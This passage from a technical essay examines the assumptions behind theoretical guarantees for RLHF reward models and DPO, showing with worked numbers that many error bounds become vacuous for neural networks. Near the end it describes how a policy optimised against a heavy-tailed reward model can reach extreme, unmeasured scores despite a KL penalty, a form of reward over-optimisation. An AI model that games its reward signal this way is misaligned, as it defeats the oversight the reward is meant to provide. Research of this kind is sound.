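‖e‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C/(γβ(1−2ε)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) + C′·B·√(λ + α2/(γβ(1−2ε)) + α1·α2·B).

Flipped labels therefore increase both the statistical error and the residual term. With 40% of labels flipped, 1 − 2ε is 0.2, so the statistical error is five times as large, and offsetting that takes 25 times as many comparisons. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the error does not vanish for neural policies.

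The minimum slope is now 1/(2 + exp(4βα0) + exp(−4βα0)). The exponents contain 4α0 instead of 2α0 because the reward depends on both the trained and the original policy, and in the proof each can contribute a difference of up to 2α0.

This makes the value bound harder to satisfy than for a reward model. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in f_θ equals the difference in their log-probabilities. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, responses of 100 and 300 tokens differ by 200, so α0 is at least 100. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 40 and γ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The reward differences that DPO uses may be far smaller, because the original policy also gives the longer response a much lower probability and most of the difference cancels, but the theorem's γ does not account for this.

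In experiments with GPT-2 Large on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the modified loss gave a mean reward of 0.99 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. This is a good reason to use the modified loss when labels are noisy, but the experiment does not depend on Assumption 4.1.

### Bounds by the size of the function class

One can avoid derivatives by treating a network as the set of reward functions it can compute. Weight vectors that compute the same rewards then count as one function, so duplicates don't cause the problems they cause for the parameter bounds.

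Zhan and colleagues took this approach in 2023 for offline preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a policy must be learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as a bound on policy loss that falls at a rate of 1/√n and grows with two quantities, the complexity of the class of reward functions and a coverage coefficient. The coefficient is the largest value, over all rewards r in the class, of

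(average error of r on the best policy's responses) / (root-mean-square error of r on the training comparisons),

where both errors are in reward differences, and the numerator compares the best policy's responses with those from a data source. A large coefficient means that some reward function looks accurate on the training data but misjudges the responses that matter.

Chen and colleagues object that nobody can compute this coefficient, because it involves the unknown true reward and a maximum over the whole class. They also object to restricting the class, since the true reward may then lie outside it. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because their own theorems assume that the true parameters lie in the ball, and a network of fixed size with bounded weights is already a restricted class.

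The complexity is a problem for large networks, though. The usual measure for a finite class is the logarithm of the number of functions in it. A network with 6 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(96 billion) settings, so this logarithm can be as large as 6.7 × 10¹⁰. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on at most 1.2 million comparisons, far fewer than this.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measures the class by its Rademacher complexity, R_n. To compute this, one assigns a random plus or minus sign to each of n comparisons, finds the function in the class whose reward differences correlate best with the signs, and averages that correlation over many draws. A class that can fit any pattern of signs has a high complexity. Theorem 1 then bounds the excess loss, the fitted model's expected loss minus the lowest in the class:

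excess loss ≤ 4W·R_n + W·C_l·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n).

C_l is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The method multiplies the loss on each comparison by an importance weight so that old responses can substitute for those of the current policy, and W is the largest such weight. In ordinary reward modelling, W = 1.

The theorem does not require the true reward to be in the class, and it uses neither the gradient bound nor the curvature bound. The value bound also has a much milder effect. With rewards between −5 and 5, C_l is about 10, so the second term is 0.086 for 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence. That is well below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both items in every pair the same reward.

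In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show what a small excess loss implies about the choices. They prove that the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's. This divergence is zero only when the two agree. The result holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, in which case training finds the closest probabilities that the model class can express.

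Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the true reward is in the class, and R_n is negligible. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess loss of 0.086 then implies a root-mean-square error of at most 0.21 in the choice probabilities, which is a meaningful guarantee. Dividing by γ converts this into a bound on the error in reward differences, but for these rewards that bound is about 4,600, again far above the maximum of 20. The guarantee therefore weakens exponentially with the value bound when it is stated for reward differences, but someone who only wants to predict choices can avoid this.

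The remaining quantity is R_n, which the paper notes goes to zero for parametric models with bounded norm as n grows without limit. At a given n, a network that can reproduce any pattern of signs with reward differences of 10 has R_n = 10. The first term is then 40, four times the largest possible loss.

W can be worse still. It is a product of two ratios, one for each response, of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the original. If the current policy makes every token of two 200-token responses 5% more likely than the original did, their comparison has a weight of about 300 million. The theorem needs an upper limit on this weight that holds for every comparison.

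A more recent theorem bounds the model's accuracy, which is the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. This is Theorem 5.7 in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), and it covers comparisons in which the winner is the best of N sampled responses and the loser is an independent sample. The theorem assumes that the class of reward functions is bounded, contains the target reward, and is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in it.

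Neural networks of a fixed size generally violate the convexity assumption, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually requires a larger one. A linear layer on frozen features, with bounded weights, satisfies it. Pukdee and colleagues trained this kind of model in their experiments on real prompts, fitting only a linear reward head on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The bound depends on the gaps between target rewards and on a quantity called connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all pairs of functions in the class, of their mean squared disagreement on training comparisons divided by their mean squared disagreement on test comparisons. It has the same role as μ, but it is defined in terms of rewards, so duplicate weight vectors don't reduce it to zero. With unlimited data, the bound's estimation-error term disappears, but the theorem still gives no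 guarantee for test pairs whose qualities are too close together.

Increasing N widens the gaps and lowers the connectivity. In the experiments with real prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. But on synthetic data with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

Wide reward gaps conflict with the assumption of a bounded class. When each response is improbable, the target reward gap between a top response and a median one is roughly (N − 1)·log 2, or about 10 points for N = 16. A class that contains this target needs a value bound of at least 5. The theorem does not specify its constant D. If D depends on the value bound through 1/γ, as in the linear case, it will grow exponentially with N.

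### Smoothness of the true reward

Luo and colleagues place the smoothness condition on the true reward instead of the network. For each response, the true reward must have a finite range and be a Hölder function of the input with smoothness β. For β = 1, this roughly means that the reward is Lipschitz in the input, and larger values require more derivatives. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The proof involves no derivatives with respect to the weights, so the networks can use ReLU units even though their second derivatives do not exist everywhere.

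The proof splits the excess loss in two. Approximation error measures how far the best network of a given size is from the true reward, and a larger network reduces it. Stochastic error comes from having finitely many comparisons, and a larger network increases it. Balancing the two determines the size. For inputs of dimension d, the width is

114·(⌊β⌋ + 1)²·d^(⌊β⌋+1),

and the depth is proportional to n^(d/(2d+4β)), apart from a logarithm. The squared error in the rewards then falls as

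(log n)²·n^(−β/(d+2β)).

Luo and colleagues' own experiment used networks far smaller than those the theorem prescribes. It had inputs of dimension 10, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons. For this setup, with β = 1, the prescribed network is 45,600 units wide and about 43,000 layers deep. The networks they trained had 3 to 13 layers and widths from 4 to 4,096, and many came close to the lowest policy loss. Performance first improved and then worsened as the networks grew, which agrees with the trade-off in the proof.

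The bound is vacuous in this case. Its main term, with the unspecified universal constant set to 1, is over 67,000, whereas the true rewards lie between −2 and 2. This term increases with n until n reaches about 26 billion, because up to that point (log n)² grows faster than n^(−1/12) shrinks. A larger β improves the rate but multiplies the constant by further powers of d. With d = 4,096 and β = 1, a million comparisons reduce the factor n^(−β/(d+2β)) by only 0.3%.

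The value bound also determines the constant κ2, the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed reward differences. The paper defines κ2 for differences up to the largest true reward, although two rewards of opposite sign can differ by twice as much. In the experiment, allowing for the larger difference lowers κ2 from 0.105 to 0.018.

For language models, the main difficulty is coverage. The theorem treats every possible response as a separate action and requires the comparisons to connect all of them, directly or through other responses. A set of n comparisons can connect at most n + 1 responses, and there are far more possible texts than that. The assumption is reasonable when people choose repeatedly from a short, fixed menu, but it fails when nearly every comparison involves two new texts.

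Luo and colleagues obtain a faster rate for the policy loss by assuming that the probability of preferring the best response to any alternative is seldom close to 1/2 (a margin condition). Without this condition, the policy loss is at most of the order of the cube root of the squared reward error. The exponent rises from 1/3 towards 1 as the margin becomes clearer. To test the effect of ambiguous labels, they replaced the choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with values between 0.4 and 0.6, and the policy loss rose with the share replaced.

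Chen and Tan also use the gaps between the best response and its alternatives. Their algorithm's policy loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, n, divided by a hardness parameter that depends on these gaps. This is much faster than 1/√n, but they assume a linear reward, for which the gradient and curvature bounds are easy to satisfy.

### The guarantees side by side

In the table, "ball" means all parameter vectors of length at most B. Measurements on a trained model give lower bounds for constants that must hold over a larger set.

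| Guarantee | What must be bounded | Over which set | Does the error vanish? | What one could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Theorem A.2 | Value, gradient, curvature | Ball, all prompts and responses | No, unless α2 = 0 | All three at the trained weights |
| Chen and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 | The same, plus Hessian entries and their gradients; μ above zero | Ball below a size limit, all responses; μ on the training data | Yes, in the parameters | μ and the derivatives at the trained weights |
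| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, Theorem 4.2 | Value, gradient and curvature of f_θ | Ball, all prompts and responses | No, unless α2 = 0 | Differences in log-probability and their derivatives |
| Zhan and colleagues | Complexity of the class, coverage coefficient | All reward functions in the class | Yes, in policy loss | Not the coverage coefficient, which needs the true reward |
| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Theorem 1 | Loss, importance weights, Rademacher complexity | All functions in the class, all comparisons | Yes, relative to the best in the class | Largest loss and weight in a sample, ability to fit random signs |
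| Pukdee and colleagues, Theorem 5.7 | Value and complexity; connectivity above zero; a convex class | All functions in the class, training and test pairs | The estimation part does, but close pairs have no guarantee | Connectivity, for a linear head on frozen features |
| Luo and colleagues, Theorem 3.9 | Range and smoothness of the true reward, coverage of responses | All inputs, every pair of responses | Yes, but very slowly for large d | Network size and which responses the data connect, but not the true reward's smoothness |

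## The reasons given for assuming the bounds

Papers that assume the three bounds usually explain in at most a sentence why a neural network would satisfy them. They cite precedent, the fact that smooth functions are bounded on bounded sets, or the way training behaves. To support a theorem like Theorem A.2, a reason has to apply to the whole parameter ball and indicate how large the constants are, because the error bound grows with them.

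### Precedent

When Chen and colleagues introduce their version of the bounds, they note that Zhu and colleagues make similar assumptions. They add that this is "common in the study of nonlinear functions", and cite two other papers as support. One, by An and colleagues, is about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

Zhu and colleagues cite no earlier work for Assumption A.1, and the only support they give is that their linear reward satisfies it. The chain of citations therefore ends without any argument about neural networks or measurements of them.

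Ray Chowdhury and colleagues appeal instead to work on policy gradient methods, where such bounds help to show that training converges. That precedent is real, but a large constant does much less harm there. A typical result, from *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), is that after T steps of training a policy by gradient ascent, the smallest squared gradient length so far is at most 12·M·R·C/T. Here M bounds the second derivative of the training objective, R the length of the parameter vector, and C the length of the features. Doubling M doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same bound, so a large constant increases computing time. In Theorem A.2, by contrast, a large α2 leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

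Li and colleagues also derive M instead of assuming it. They get M = 8RC³ + C² from the limits on the features and parameters. The derivation relies on their policy being log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term.

The value bound also matters more in some proofs than in others, even within one paper. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues modify the DPO loss to correct for flipped labels, and the flips add variance to the modified loss. They state that for a bounded f_θ this variance (before a final rescaling of the loss) is at most a constant times ε(1 − ε), where ε is the flip rate. They do not compute the constant, but their formulas give 16β²α0², which is 1,600 when α0 = 100 and β = 0.1. In their error bound, the same values make 1/γ about 2 × 10¹⁷, because γ shrinks exponentially. Since the same assumption can do little harm in one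 proof and make the result of another useless, precedent is a poor reason for adopting it.

### Finite constants and useful constants

A continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum. The parameter ball is closed and bounded, and there are finitely many texts of limited length over a fixed vocabulary, so the bounds α0, α1 and α2 all exist if the reward, its gradient and its Hessian are continuous in the weights. Networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU generally meet this condition, but ReLU networks do not, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.

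This argument is valid and covers the whole ball, but it doesn't show how large the bounds are. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that the minimum slope must lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the reward differences are bounded. This is true, and the slope never exceeds 1/4, but the minimum could still be 0.1 or 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Even in a simple network, a finite constant can be very large. In a ten-layer linear network with one unit per layer, the reward is the product of the ten weights and the input, which we take to be between −1 and 1. If every weight is 1, the parameter vector has length 3.2 and the reward is at most 1. But in a ball of radius 10, all ten weights can equal 3.16, and the reward can reach 100,000. Doubling the radius multiplies this maximum by 1,024. At α0 = 100,000, the minimum slope is about exp(−200,000), so Theorem A.2 holds but its bound is useless.

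Some conclusions require only that the constants be finite. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose a variant of DPO in which a badly mislabelled comparison has almost no influence on the trained model. Their Corollary 1 assumes that the gradient of the policy's log-probability is bounded and Lipschitz in the parameters, and they give no reason for the assumption where they state it.

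The gradient bound does not have to be small for the corollary to hold. The loss multiplies the gradient from each comparison by a positive power of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. If the model favours the truly better response by 10 points and the label is wrong, this probability is 0.000045. With a power of 1, a gradient of length 1,000 shrinks to 0.045. As the lead grows, the product goes to zero whatever the bound is.

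(The limit is an idealisation. Suppose the reference policy has the same architecture as the trained one. The gradient bound then limits the reward that DPO uses to β times the bound times the distance between the two parameter vectors, so the lead cannot grow forever with the weights fixed.)

Theorem A.2 is different because its conclusion is a number, so knowing that the constants are finite does not show whether the residual term is small enough.

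### The length of a trained parameter vector

Another argument is that trained networks have moderate weights, so a ball of moderate radius should contain them. Chen and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that fine-tuning language models inspired them to "compress the parameter solution space". Fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights and may not move far from them.

But their ball is centred on zero, so its radius must be at least the length of the whole parameter vector, even if fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance of only 1. A short move allows a small radius only if the ball is centred on the pre-trained vector θ₀, which the proof of Theorem A.2 also allows.

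The length of a trained vector θ̂ also shows only that θ̂ can lie in the ball. It is not evidence about the gradient or curvature at other points, or about whether the true parameter vector θ* is in the ball.

The assumed location of θ* is hard to support with any measurement. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption that θ* exists on the grounds that people always use neural networks to learn rewards, which "essentially defaults to this assumption". But fitting a network to human choices does not ensure that some setting of its weights reproduces the probabilities of those choices. They acknowledge part of this problem in their conclusion, leaving open whether a meaningful bound still holds if the optimal parameters lie outside the allowed set.

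The true rewards may also require a large value bound. If only one labeler in a million would prefer a page of random characters to a sensible answer, the two rewards differ by 13.8 under the Bradley–Terry model, so α0 must be at least 6.9. Assumption A.1 applies to such a page even if no labeler sees it.

### A lemma that keeps the parameters in a ball

Li and colleagues go further than the papers above by proving that the parameters stay bounded during training. Their Lemma 19 applies to gradient ascent, whether it uses the full set of prompts or one prompt at a time. If the true parameter vector and the starting point both have length at most D, every later parameter vector has length at most 3D. They conclude that parameters from gradient-based training are "naturally constrained to lie within a compact set".

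The lemma concerns the training of a policy on known rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The true reward is linear, r = θ*ᵀφ, and the policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(θᵀφ). In this setting, the gradient of the objective has a convenient form:

gradient = V(θ)·(θ* − θ),

where V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, averaged over the training prompts. A gradient step of size η therefore gives

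θ_new − θ* = (I − η·V(θ))·(θ − θ*).

The eigenvalues of V(θ) lie between 0 and C². With the lemma's step size of 1/M, the eigenvalues of I − η·V(θ) lie between 0 and 1, so no step can increase the distance to θ*. That distance starts at no more than 2D, and θ* has length at most D, so the length of θ stays within 3D.

The lemma's proof works for any step size η up to 2/C², which is much larger than 1/M, so the step size is not the main obstacle to using the lemma more widely. The proof also doesn't use the feature coverage condition that the paper's main theorems need.

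The assumption of linear features matters far more. In a deep network, the features change with the weights, so the gradient does not have the form V(θ)·(θ* − θ). A step that improves the policy can then increase the distance to θ*, for example by moving towards a copy of θ* with two hidden units swapped.

Known rewards are just as important, and a reward model trained on comparisons does not have them. Because the rewards contain no noise, every prompt's gradient is zero at θ*, so θ* is a fixed point of training. Li and colleagues show that with enough varied prompts, θ* is, with high probability, the only stationary point within the radius 3D. Exact recovery of θ* from a finite sample would be impossible if the labels were random.

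The lemma's conclusion can fail for comparisons even when the reward is linear. Suppose the reward is θx, with true parameter θ* = 1, and the inputs 1 and 0 are compared once. Input 1 wins with probability 73%. Starting from θ = 0 with D = 1, the lemma's step size is 1/25. If input 1 wins, minimising the comparison loss with this step size takes θ past the lemma's limit of 3 after about 550 steps and past 10 after about 550,000.

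Even where the lemma applies, 3D can be too large a value of B for a useful error bound. If the true rewards lie between −5 and 5, a parameter vector three times as long can produce rewards between −15 and 15. The minimum slope falls from about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ over the original range to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ over the wider one.

### Weights that keep growing

The growth in the example occurs because the data are separable, meaning that some parameter vector gives the winner the higher reward in every pair. With a linear reward, multiplying such a vector by a number above 1 widens the winner's lead in every pair and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so it has no finite minimiser.

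Soudry and colleagues analysed this case for a linear model with the logistic loss in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018). They showed that the length of the weight vector grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction converges. Lyu and Li extended the analysis to homogeneous networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020). In a homogeneous network, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L, as in an L-layer ReLU network without bias terms. Once the training loss is low enough, the length of the weight vector grows like (log t)^(1/L), where t is the training time.

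This growth is very slow for a deep network, but the rewards scale with the L-th power of the weights' length, so they still grow like log t. A moderate weight length is therefore not enough to keep the rewards in a narrow range.

Logarithmic growth is also slow enough that a short training run may show little of it. A single pass of training produces a finite parameter vector, so some ball contains it. But the radius needed to contain it then depends on when training stops, not only on the data or human preferences.

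Theorem A.2 avoids infinite weights by minimising the loss over the ball. In the example with one comparison, this estimator returns θ̂ = B, whatever the true parameter is. The radius therefore determines the fitted reward, so it is more than a technical condition.

Besides separable data, normalisation layers can also make weights grow. Many networks contain these layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. If one immediately follows a weight matrix, the length of that matrix has almost no effect on the output. The gradient with respect to the matrix is therefore almost perpendicular to it, and a step perpendicular to a vector always makes the vector longer. Merrill and colleagues reported in 2021 that the parameter norm of T5, a transformer language model, grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps during pre-training. Steps of equal length in unrelated directions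 would produce the same rate.

### What weight decay limits

Weight decay counteracts this growth by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. Most language models are trained with a form of the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates so that each weight usually moves by about η or less.

Under the assumption about update sizes, weight decay limits each weight to a size of 1/λ. If all updates push a weight in the same direction, it stops growing at this size because the decay cancels the update. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, and a network with 6 billion weights of that size would have a parameter vector of length 775,000.

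The usual length is much smaller because updates partly cancel. If successive updates have unrelated directions, each step adds about η²d to the squared length, where d is the number of weights, and the decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of the squared length. These effects balance when the length is √(ηd/(2λ)). The table gives this length for 6 billion weights, with step sizes chosen to illustrate pre-training and fine-tuning.

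| | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| Decay strength λ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Typical weight at balance | 0.039 | 0.0071 |
| Length of the parameter vector at balance | 3,000 | 550 |
| Steps to remove most of the gap in squared length, 1/(2ηλ) | 17,000 | 500,000 |

The length at balance depends on the optimiser's settings, so it is not evidence of the length of θ*. A reward model also does not get near this balance in a short run. One pass over 33,000 prompts in batches of 64 takes about 500 steps. In that time, with the fine-tuning settings in the table, weight decay removes only 0.05% of the original length.

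A penalty on the distance from the pre-trained weights would give a firmer limit. Suppose the training objective is the comparison loss plus (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖², and the model initially gives all responses equal rewards. The objective then starts at 0.69. If training ends with a lower value, the distance from θ₀ is below √(2 × 0.69/λ), or about 12 for λ = 0.01. This argument works for any network, but it limits only the trained parameters θ̂, and the true parameters may be farther from θ₀.

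### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

In *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020), Radiya-Dixit and Wang measured the distance between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights of BERT, an early transformer language model. They found that the fine-tuned models stayed close to the pre-trained one, though the distance varied between layers.

For a reward model, the step size gives an estimate of how far training moves the weights from their pre-trained values. In 500 steps of size 0.00001, each weight moves by at most about 0.005. With 6 billion weights, the total distance is at most about 390, or about 17 if the steps have unrelated directions. These are estimates for one choice of settings, but they suggest that a ball around the pre-trained weights could have a much smaller radius than the 1,500 needed for a ball around zero.

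In Theorem A.2's condition, α2/γ + α1·α2·B < 16α1², shrinking the ball's radius B directly reduces only the second term. If the trained model's rewards run from −5 to 5, then α0 is at least 5 on any ball that contains the trained weights, so the first term alone still requires the gradient to change by at most 0.07% per point of reward. A smaller ball would therefore have to help mainly by lowering α2 relative to α1².

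### The bounds as regularity conditions

A defender of these assumptions can reply that nobody should substitute measured values into the resulting theorems. Theorists commonly assume that functions are bounded and smooth to exclude pathological cases, then study how the error depends on the quantities of interest. The constants in such a theorem come from a chain of worst-case inequalities. On this view, a vacuous error bound shows that the inequalities are loose, but the theorem can still give the correct rate or identify the better of two methods.

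This defence works well for some results, including two that a reader can learn from without knowing any of the constants. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues find that flipped labels multiply the statistical error by 1/(1 − 2ε), whatever the size of α0. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues show that fitting complete rankings has a lower asymptotic variance than splitting them into pairs.

The defence is weaker for Theorem A.2 when α2 is positive, because the residual term keeps the rate from vanishing. Comparing networks of different sizes is also a problem, because the constants change with the network. If a typical weight keeps the same size, B grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so B² grows in proportion to that number. The part of the residual term under the square root then grows at least tenfold when the network has ten times as many parameters, unless the other constants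 fall. So one cannot hold B, α1 and α2 fixed and read the theorem's dependence on d as a scaling law.

The defence also limits what a paper may claim. Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that their results "validate the empirical success of existing RLHF algorithms in InstructGPT", and Li and colleagues present theirs as evidence for why language models generalise after RLHF. Both papers rely mainly on linear rewards, for which the curvature problem does not arise. But a claim about why a particular trained system works requires a rate, assumptions that describe the system, and constants small enough for the bound to apply at its sample size.

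### What a local guarantee would have to prove

It would be better to require the bounds only near the trained weights, because the proof of Theorem A.2 uses them only on the straight line from θ* to θ̂.

A local proof could also improve the minimum slope by using each pair's slope at the trained weights, divided by e^s, instead of the smallest slope for any allowed pair. Here s is the most that the pair's reward difference changes between θ̂ and any other point on the line. The logarithm of the logistic function's slope never changes faster than the function's argument, so the pair's slope changes by a factor of at most e^s. The gradient bound gives s ≤ 2α1·ρ, where ρ is the distance from θ* to θ̂, so this bound is useful only if ρ is not much larger than 1/α1. With ρ = 17 and α1 = 1, the factor could be as large as e³⁴, although the rewards may actually change far less.

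The local bounds must hold at every point on the line, not only at its ends. The loss must also curve upwards along the line strongly enough to outweigh the second-derivative part of its Hessian. For a guarantee about a policy, the gradient bound must also cover the responses the policy will produce, which may differ from those in the comparisons.

The choice of centre affects the probability statement. One can fix a ball around the pre-trained weights before seeing the data, because those weights do not depend on the comparisons. Training makes the final weights depend on the comparisons, so a proof that uses a ball around the trained weights must either hold for every centre that training could have produced or use separate data to check the bounds.

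Finally, anyone applying a local theorem needs a reason to believe that θ* is nearby. Developers can measure how far training moved the weights, but not how far the trained weights are from a parameter vector that reproduces human choice probabilities. Chen and colleagues assume a ball small enough to exclude distant solutions. Proving closeness would mean showing that every distant parameter vector fits the comparisons worse by more than the label noise could explain, and that requires some control over the network outside the local region.

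## Checking the bound on reward values

The value bound α0 affects Theorem A.2 only through the minimum slope γ, which depends on reward differences. A check of the bound should therefore measure D, the largest difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to each prompt's rewards can reduce α0 to D/2 but no lower, and γ is then the slope of the logistic function at D.

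### Measuring the range

A histogram of raw scores is a poor guide to D because it mixes differences between responses with differences between prompts. Pukdee and colleagues built a test set from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, keeping only pairs in which the correct answer outscored the wrong one by at least 2 points. When they pooled all the problems, the scores of correct and wrong answers still overlapped heavily.

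Centring the scores removes each prompt's offset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracts the mean score of up to twelve reference responses to the same prompt, sampled separately from other language models. This leaves every difference within a prompt unchanged, but the centred scores depend on which model wrote the references. For the value bound, it is better to subtract the midpoint between a prompt's highest and lowest scores. If four responses score −9, 4, 4 and 4, the largest absolute score is 9.75 after subtracting their mean, but 6.5, or D/2, after subtracting the midpoint.

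Developers should use centred scores only for this check. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. For all six open reward models they tested, centring the scores lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The comparison loss does not constrain the per-prompt offsets that centring removes, but in trained models these offsets still contain information about quality.

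It is worth recording the differences for three sets of responses:

- **Training pairs.** The proof of Theorem A.2 uses the slope only for these.
- **Held-out pairs.** A much narrower range here suggests that the model has memorised some training labels.
- **Responses from a policy trained against the reward model**, each paired with the starting model's response to the same prompt. Assumption A.1 covers these too, and the policy actively looks for high scores.

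For each set, one should report the number of pairs and the upper percentiles as well as the maximum.

### Published ranges

Benchmark results provide little information about D. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scores models by accuracy, and in its "Ties" subset it also checks whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Doubling every reward would change neither the accuracy nor the outcome of that check.

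Some papers do contain enough information to put a lower limit on D. The last two columns below are calculated from their scores.

| Scoring model | Responses compared | Difference | α0 at least | γ at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | One-token answers to one prompt | 14.2 | 7.1 | 0.0000007 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Answers from an early and a later policy | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0.0013 |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | Best sequence found by search and average generated text | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
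| Apertus 1.5's judge | Best and worst of several responses | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.018 |

The first row comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For GRM-Gemma2-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens, "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.562, while slurs and words for violent crimes scored as low as −9.625.

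The second row uses results from *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which is not the paper on the tighter parameter bound. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained language models over three rounds and used GRM-Llama3-8B to score the answers to a fixed set of test prompts. The average score was −6.02 for DPO after the first round and 0.61 for their own method after the third. Both averages cover the same prompts, so the offsets cancel, and the scores must differ by at least 6.63 on at least one prompt.

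The Starling figures come from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). They are less informative because the sequences do not share a prompt and the search was only for high scores.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports scores from a judge that rates responses from 1 to 5. These scores are not Bradley–Terry rewards, so the γ in the table applies only if one uses them as rewards.

The first row rules out any α0 below 7.1 for GRM-Gemma2-2B. In the earlier linear example, with 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the corresponding γ would give an error bound of about 290,000, while the largest possible error is 28. But developers rarely ask labelers to compare one-token answers, so the slope over the actual training pairs may be much larger. Someone with access to those pairs could use that slope in the part of the proof that concerns the trained weights.

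### Why the observed maximum is too low

Even at the trained weights, which are only one point in the ball, any sample can miss the response with the most extreme score.

The tails of the score distribution determine how much a larger sample would raise the maximum. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider distributions in which the probability of a value beyond t is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^k), where K sets the scale. A normal distribution has k = 2, an exponential one has k = 1, and smaller values of k mean heavier tails. Their Lemma 2.1 shows that for k below 1, the expected maximum of n draws grows no faster than (log n)^(1/k), and that it grows this fast for some distributions. The same formula gives the familiar rates of log n for k = 1 and √(log n) for k = 2.

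Suppose that the largest difference among 1,000 pairs is 5, where the slope is 0.0066. Extrapolating at these rates gives:

| Tail | Largest of 1 million | Largest of 1 billion | Slope at the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.00017 |
| k = 1 | 10 | 15 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| k = 1/2 | 20 | 45 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

A sample of 1,000 pairs cannot reliably distinguish these cases, since they differ mainly in events too rare to appear in it.

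(Strictly speaking, no reward model has heavy tails, because finitely many possible inputs can only produce bounded scores. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed one fits it well and its values get large enough.)

Optimisation makes the tails of the reward distribution matter more. RLHF usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the original model, but Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, this penalty does not necessarily keep the policy's scores in the range already measured.

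Suppose, for example, that a policy produces a response scoring 1,000 once in every 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the original model, whose average score is 0. This raises its average reward by about 1. If the original model produces such a response with probability 10⁻⁹, as it might under a heavy tail, the KL divergence is only about 0.013. Under an exponential tail, the probability would be about e^(−1000) and the divergence about 1. As the high-scoring responses become rarer and more extreme, with the same gain in average reward, the divergence approaches zero under the heavy tail but stays near 1 under the exponential tail.

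If rewards have light tails, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward, though not the score of every response. Assuming a small α0 rules out heavy tails from the start, so that assumption cannot be used to show that a policy will stay in the measured range.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real models. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling, and 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both Starling and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores looked approximately normal, except that the evidence was ambiguous for Starling's scores on random tokens. A gradient-guided search found no sequence that scored above 2.24. These results suggest that both models' scores have light tails, but the search could have missed sequences with extreme scores.

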